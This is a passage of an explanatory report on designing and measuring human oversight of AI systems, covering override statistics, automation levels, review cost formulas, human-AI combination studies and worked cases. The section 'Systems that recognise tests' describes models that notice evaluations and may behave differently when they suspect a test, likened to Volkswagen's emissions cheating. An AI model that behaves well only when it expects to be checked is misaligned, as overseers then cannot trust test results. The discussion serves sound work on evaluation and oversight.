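When people override a system, the company can check what share of the overrides improved the outcome. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. An official changes 100 of its decisions, correcting 40 errors but replacing 60 correct decisions with wrong ones:

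| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 900 | 100 |
| The system with the official | 880 | 120 |

The official's overrides caused more mistakes than they corrected, even though an override rate of 10% might look like conscientious work. But the consequences of each override also matter. If the 40 corrections kept families from losing their income and the 60 mistakes delayed payments by a day, the official did more good than harm.

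For some decisions, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Independent experts can review such cases without seeing the algorithm's recommendation or the judge's decision, though the experts may be wrong too.

The most direct test compares results with and without the person. A company can have a reviewer check a random half of its cases and let the system decide the rest alone. If this is too dangerous, the company can replay old cases whose correct answers are now known.

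Such comparisons often show no gain from combining a person and a machine. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when the people were better than the AI at the task and made them worse when the AI was better. One likely reason is that a person who is less accurate than the system will often override it when it is right. A reviewer who improves the results today may make them worse after the system's next upgrade, so the company has to repeat the comparison then.

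Despite this finding, oversight can be useful even when the AI is better than the person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a person can reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and producing better results together than either could alone. Vaccaro's comparison measures the last, which is the hardest to achieve. A reviewer who stopped a few disastrous decisions could be worth having even if they slightly lowered the average quality of decisions.

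An ordinary comparison will rarely detect the benefit of a reviewer who prevents rare disasters. If a disaster occurs once in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer prevents half of them, a trial with 10,000 decisions in each group would average one disaster without the reviewer and half a disaster with one. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Planted faults and drills are more useful for rare dangers because the company doesn't have to wait for a real one.

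### Systems that recognise tests

Companies use tests of AI systems to decide how much human oversight each one needs. The results are a reliable guide only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an evaluation.

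A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, in which case good results may show only how it behaves when it expects to be checked. Testers would want to compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, but if it suspected one in 96% of runs, a set of 200 would include only about eight in which it didn't. Even if the model behaved well in all eight, it could still misbehave up to 31% of the time when it suspects nothing, at 95% confidence. Those eight runs may also be unusual in other ways, and the model might have recognised a test in some of them without leaving any sign of it.

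This problem also occurs in simpler machines. For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and applied full pollution controls only during it. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

Some tests of human oversight work even if the agent can recognise a test. If a company plants a fault in an agent's finished work, the agent can't react, so the result depends on the reviewer. The reviewer might also recognise the test, as people often do when they know that someone is studying them, so the planted fault has to look like ordinary work. A drill with a simulated fault can measure how quickly staff respond, whatever the agent believes. But a drill in which staff ask the agent to stop shows only that it obeys in drills, which is another reason to have a way of stopping it that doesn't depend on its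 cooperation.

More realistic tests may help, and so may records of what the system does in real use. But in real use, the first sign of a problem may be the harm itself. A company can start with tasks whose results it can reverse and check the records before it lets the system do more. If an agent has passed every test but could still delete the customer database, the company needs a copy of the database that the agent can't reach.

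## Deciding where a person belongs

A company that tests its oversight may find that a reviewer who approves hundreds of routine commands a day prevents almost nothing, while nobody checks the monthly change that could destroy its customer records. It then has to choose which decisions people should make. The labels "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are too coarse for that choice, because a person and a machine can share a task in many ways.

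### Levels of automation

A finer scale came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, looked at how a computer could share control with an operator who guides a distant vehicle and its mechanical arm. They described ten levels of automation, which engineers now usually quote in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
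|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does the whole job |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only in cases the program selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

If the reviewer does not respond, the action waits at level 5, where the human is in the loop, and goes ahead at level 6, where the human is on the loop. A designer choosing between the levels can ask which outcome would do less harm.

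Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, because a single number can't describe a system that automates some parts of a job and not others. A bank's fraud software, for example, might collect and score payment records by itself, prompt an employee to decide whether to block a payment, and then block it if the employee agrees. The employee appears to make the decision, but knows only which records the software collected and how it scored them.

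In 1951, a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and many designers have used such lists to assign tasks. Bainbridge thought the lists were no longer enough because they ignore how the person and the computer fit together and how operators keep their skills and motivation. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the method altogether. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation changes how people work, so designers should ask how people and machines can work together instead of which should do each task.

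Once the bank's software scores every payment, the employee loses practice at reading the records, just as Bainbridge's operators lost practice at running a plant. The employee then becomes worse at the decision the bank left to a person.

Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted that automation changes human activity and can create new work coordinating with the machine. The objection is a good reason to distrust a division of tasks that hasn't been tested in practice. But the bank still has to decide whether a suspicious payment waits for an employee, and advice to make employees and software work well together doesn't settle that. The bank can choose a provisional division, then measure how well the employee and the software perform together after several months.

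### When a person can decide each case

A designer can go through a system's decisions one kind at a time and ask five questions about each:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the person have time to understand the case and act? | Protect the system automatically or slow it down |
| Does the person have information that doesn't come from the system? | Provide another source |
| Can the person's decision change the outcome? | Give the person that power or drop the review |
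| Can the reviewers keep up with the cases? | Send them fewer cases or add reviewers |
| Would a mistake be costly or permanent enough to justify waiting? | Let the system act and check a sample later |

When a failure takes only seconds, Bainbridge's rule on speed answers the question about time. The question about information is easier to get wrong, because a person may have independent information and not use it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, even though they could see the images the whole time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend writing down a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, which should help but takes longer.

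Better software can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites another experiment, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data-protection law, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person if a machine makes them alone. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators don't accept a token review as a way around this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. The essay proposes asking whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI. A company can check this by having reviewers do some cases unaided.

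To manage the volume of reviews, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers. Without such a rule, reviewers will usually handle the extra cases by spending less time on each, and the company may not notice.

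The same framework leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. It sends a person any action that is high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar, that reaches outside the organisation, or about which the system has low confidence. Software can recognise a payment to an outside account quite reliably, but it is much less reliable at recognising an unfamiliar situation or its own misplaced confidence, so a company shouldn't depend on unfamiliarity and low confidence alone to bring in a person.

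### What a review is worth

Whether a mistake is costly enough to justify waiting is partly a matter of arithmetic. Reviewing an action pays if

*p* × *m* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *m* is the share of harmful actions that only the person would catch, and *L* is the loss from one harmful action. The loss from review, *c*, covers the reviewer's time, the delay, and the harmless actions the reviewer blocks.

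Suppose, purely for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that each harmful action costs $1 million. The expected loss is then $100 per action. Anthropic's study of permission prompts supplies two values for *m*, since testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands but only 0.57% were caught by a tester and missed by the classifier:

| Other protection | *m* | Value of one review |
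|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | $13.60 |
| A classifier | 0.57% | $0.57 |

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes 30 seconds per review, the time costs $0.50. If the reviewer also blocks one harmless action in 200, at $20 each, that adds $0.10. The total of $0.60 is much less than a review is worth without the classifier, and slightly more than it is worth with it. But the 0.57% is based on only six commands. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, which would make a review worth between about $0.20 and $1.20, so we can't tell from these figures whether to keep the reviewer.

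The company can gain more by choosing which actions to review. Suppose software can flag 1% of actions that include half of the harmful ones. One in 200 flagged actions is then harmful, and reviewing a flagged action is worth $28.50 even with the classifier in place. Reviewing any other action is worth about $0.29, so the company should stop reviewing those.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an earlier test of this kind for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It weighs each one's misses and false alarms by what they cost and by how often failures happen. In this invented example, a missed failure costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $100:

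| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10% | 2% |
| False alarms | 1% | 5% |
| Expected cost per check if one check in 1,000 involves a failure | $11.00 | $7.00 |
| Expected cost per check if one in 10,000 does | $2.00 | $5.20 |

The machine misses far fewer failures than the person in both rows, but when failures are very rare, its false alarms outweigh the person's misses. In that case, choosing by catch rate alone would wrongly favor the machine.

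Both tests treat each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an unchecked error can spread through later actions that nobody checks either. If *a* is the share of actions without review, *h* the expected harm from one such action by itself, and β the strength of this spread, the cost per action is

(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest share, *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), provided this lies between 0 and 1. With a review cost of $3, a harm of $1 and β = 1.28, it is 0.78, so the company should review about a fifth of its actions even though a review costs three times the harm it prevents directly. This lowers the cost per action only slightly, from $2.28 with no review to $2.22. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch everything, so the saving could easily disappear with real reviewers.

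A company rarely knows *p* well. By the rule of three, an agent must complete about 30,000 actions without causing harm before the company can be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 10,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is sensible, but a few hundred good results are not enough when one failure costs $1 million.

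An average also understates losses that a company couldn't survive. A firm with $500,000 in the bank should pay more than $0.57 to avoid a small chance of losing $1 million. And *L* has to include harm to people outside the company, which the company has a reason to leave out.

### Where people add accuracy

The value of *m* depends on whether the person can recognise errors the machine can't. The review that Wilson and colleagues cite, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), used 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to measure how much a person adds or takes away. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, on a scale where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

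The combination gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for two of its tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, which would explain why combining the two improved results on the bird task and worsened them on the hotel review task.

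These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

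Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, but it fits the earlier finding. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input, so the person could mistakenly override the AI's good answers.

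There are exceptions to the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. The result was more mixed in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), in which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 American doctors write treatment plans for real cases that generalists such as family doctors had referred to specialists. AI help improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems alone, because the doctors often left out good suggestions. If the doctors had included those suggestions, the combined plans would have beaten those of either doctors or AI alone. So the doctors knew things that the AI didn't, and the plans fell short because of how the doctors combined their own knowledge with the AI's.

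A large Swedish trial shows the benefit of dividing work better between radiologists and AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this standard reading or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them.

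| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found more of the cancers without more false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported 12% fewer later diagnoses, but the trial's confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial can't establish a reduction. It does show that screening with AI was not much worse, which was the trial's main question.

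Radiologists also had 44% less to read, according to an earlier analysis of the trial cited in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If 100 examinations normally need 200 readings, a 44% cut leaves 112, so most women's images had one reader instead of two. Second readers saw only the cases where another opinion was most likely to matter.

The trial is good evidence for moving people to the difficult cases. It can't show whether they could be removed, because at least one radiologist read every woman's images. Testing that would require a third group whose images only the AI read.

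### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Many people would want a human to make certain decisions even if a machine made fewer mistakes. The use of lethal force is the hardest example. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person deciding on that attack. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

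The title of Stanciuc's article summarizes the argument from responsibility. A court can try a soldier who knowingly shoots a civilian, but if a weapon kills a civilian because of a pattern nobody foresaw, there may be no one who chose that death. Holding the commander who sent the weapon responsible works when the commander could roughly predict what it would do, but it works badly when the weapon adapts. Requiring a soldier to press "approve" doesn't solve the problem either if the soldier has five seconds and sees only the weapon's own assessment.

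The argument from dignity is that nobody should die because a program matched them to a pattern, and that anyone who takes a life should understand what they are doing and be able to refuse. Consent can be another reason to involve a person. A patient can agree to let software read a scan, but a civilian in a war zone hasn't agreed to let software decide whether they live. Consent can also be a reason to use the machine, since a patient who prefers a more accurate machine has as good a claim as one who wants a doctor.

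The harm done by worse decisions counts against all this. Suppose a sensor picks out 1,000 civilians as possible targets, and a machine would wrongly attack 20 of them while soldiers would wrongly attack 30. If we insisted on soldiers, ten more civilians would die, and it is hard to see how dying by a human decision respects their dignity.

Supporters of human decisions can reply that such figures are hard to trust in war, where the enemy adapts and tests don't resemble battle. They can add that a software fault may repeat in every copy of a weapon, whereas soldiers make different mistakes and some refuse unlawful orders. These points are serious, but they concern which option does more harm, so they give no reason to prefer a human if good evidence shows that the machine is safer overall.

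A better reply is that an army could use both, by requiring a soldier to authorise each attack and letting the machine veto it. At most 20 of the 1,000 civilians would then die, because the machine would block the attacks on the rest, and fewer would die if the soldiers recognised some of those 20 as civilians. A responsible person would still make each decision to kill. However, the army would miss more real threats, which can also lead to deaths. This arrangement suits decisions where wrongly holding back usually does less harm than wrongly acting. It doesn't help with a medical diagnosis, where missing a disease and treating a healthy person can both do serious harm, so accuracy and the patient's wishes should count for more.

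If a person has to make the decision for moral reasons, the relevant comparison is between that person's accuracy with and without the AI, rather than between the person and the AI working alone. On average, the AI's help improves accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's answer led them to correct 110 mistakes and to abandon 23 answers that had been right.

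### Three cases

The procedure gives different results for a power line, a programming agent and a disability benefit. All the amounts below are invented.

When a short circuit hits a power line, equipment has to disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. Nobody can respond that quickly, so *m* is zero and human approval isn't worthwhile, however large the possible loss. An automatic switch should act alone, at a current engineers have chosen beforehand. Reconnecting the line after a repair, however, can wait. A mistake could electrocute someone, and the operator can phone the repair crew to ask whether everyone is clear. A person should make that decision, with a lock on the switch in case the person is wrong.

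A classifier and a file system that can undo changes will usually control a programming agent's routine commands better than a tired programmer can. Some other actions are better left entirely to a person. For example, Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

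Now suppose that once a month the agent moves the company's live customer database. The chance of a disaster is one in 100, the loss would be $1 million, and an engineer reviewing the move would catch 10% of the disasters that the other checks miss. The review is worth $1,000 and costs perhaps $200, so it is worth doing. But if the company first makes a copy that it can restore in an hour, the loss might fall to $20,000 and the value of the review to $20. The copy does more good than the review, and the engineer's time is then better spent testing that the copy can be restored.

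The last case is a government agency whose software recommends ending a disabled person's benefit. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong, an official would catch 30% of the wrong ones, and a wrongful decision does $5,000 of harm to the claimant. A review would then prevent an average of $75 of harm. If 45 minutes of the official's time and the delay together cost $100, the review fails the cost test.

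The agency should keep the official anyway. The claimant never agreed to let software decide, may lose the income they live on, and deserves an explanation from someone who can change the result. The agency can require both the software and the official to recommend ending a benefit before it does so, so that the official's mistakes can't end a benefit the software would have continued. The official should read the file and hear from the claimant before seeing the software's recommendation.

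This review costs the agency $25 more per case than the errors it prevents, a cost it can publish and defend. The review also limits each official to about ten cases a day. If managers assign 80, each claimant gets less than six minutes, and the agency can no longer justify the cost by saying that a person has considered the case.
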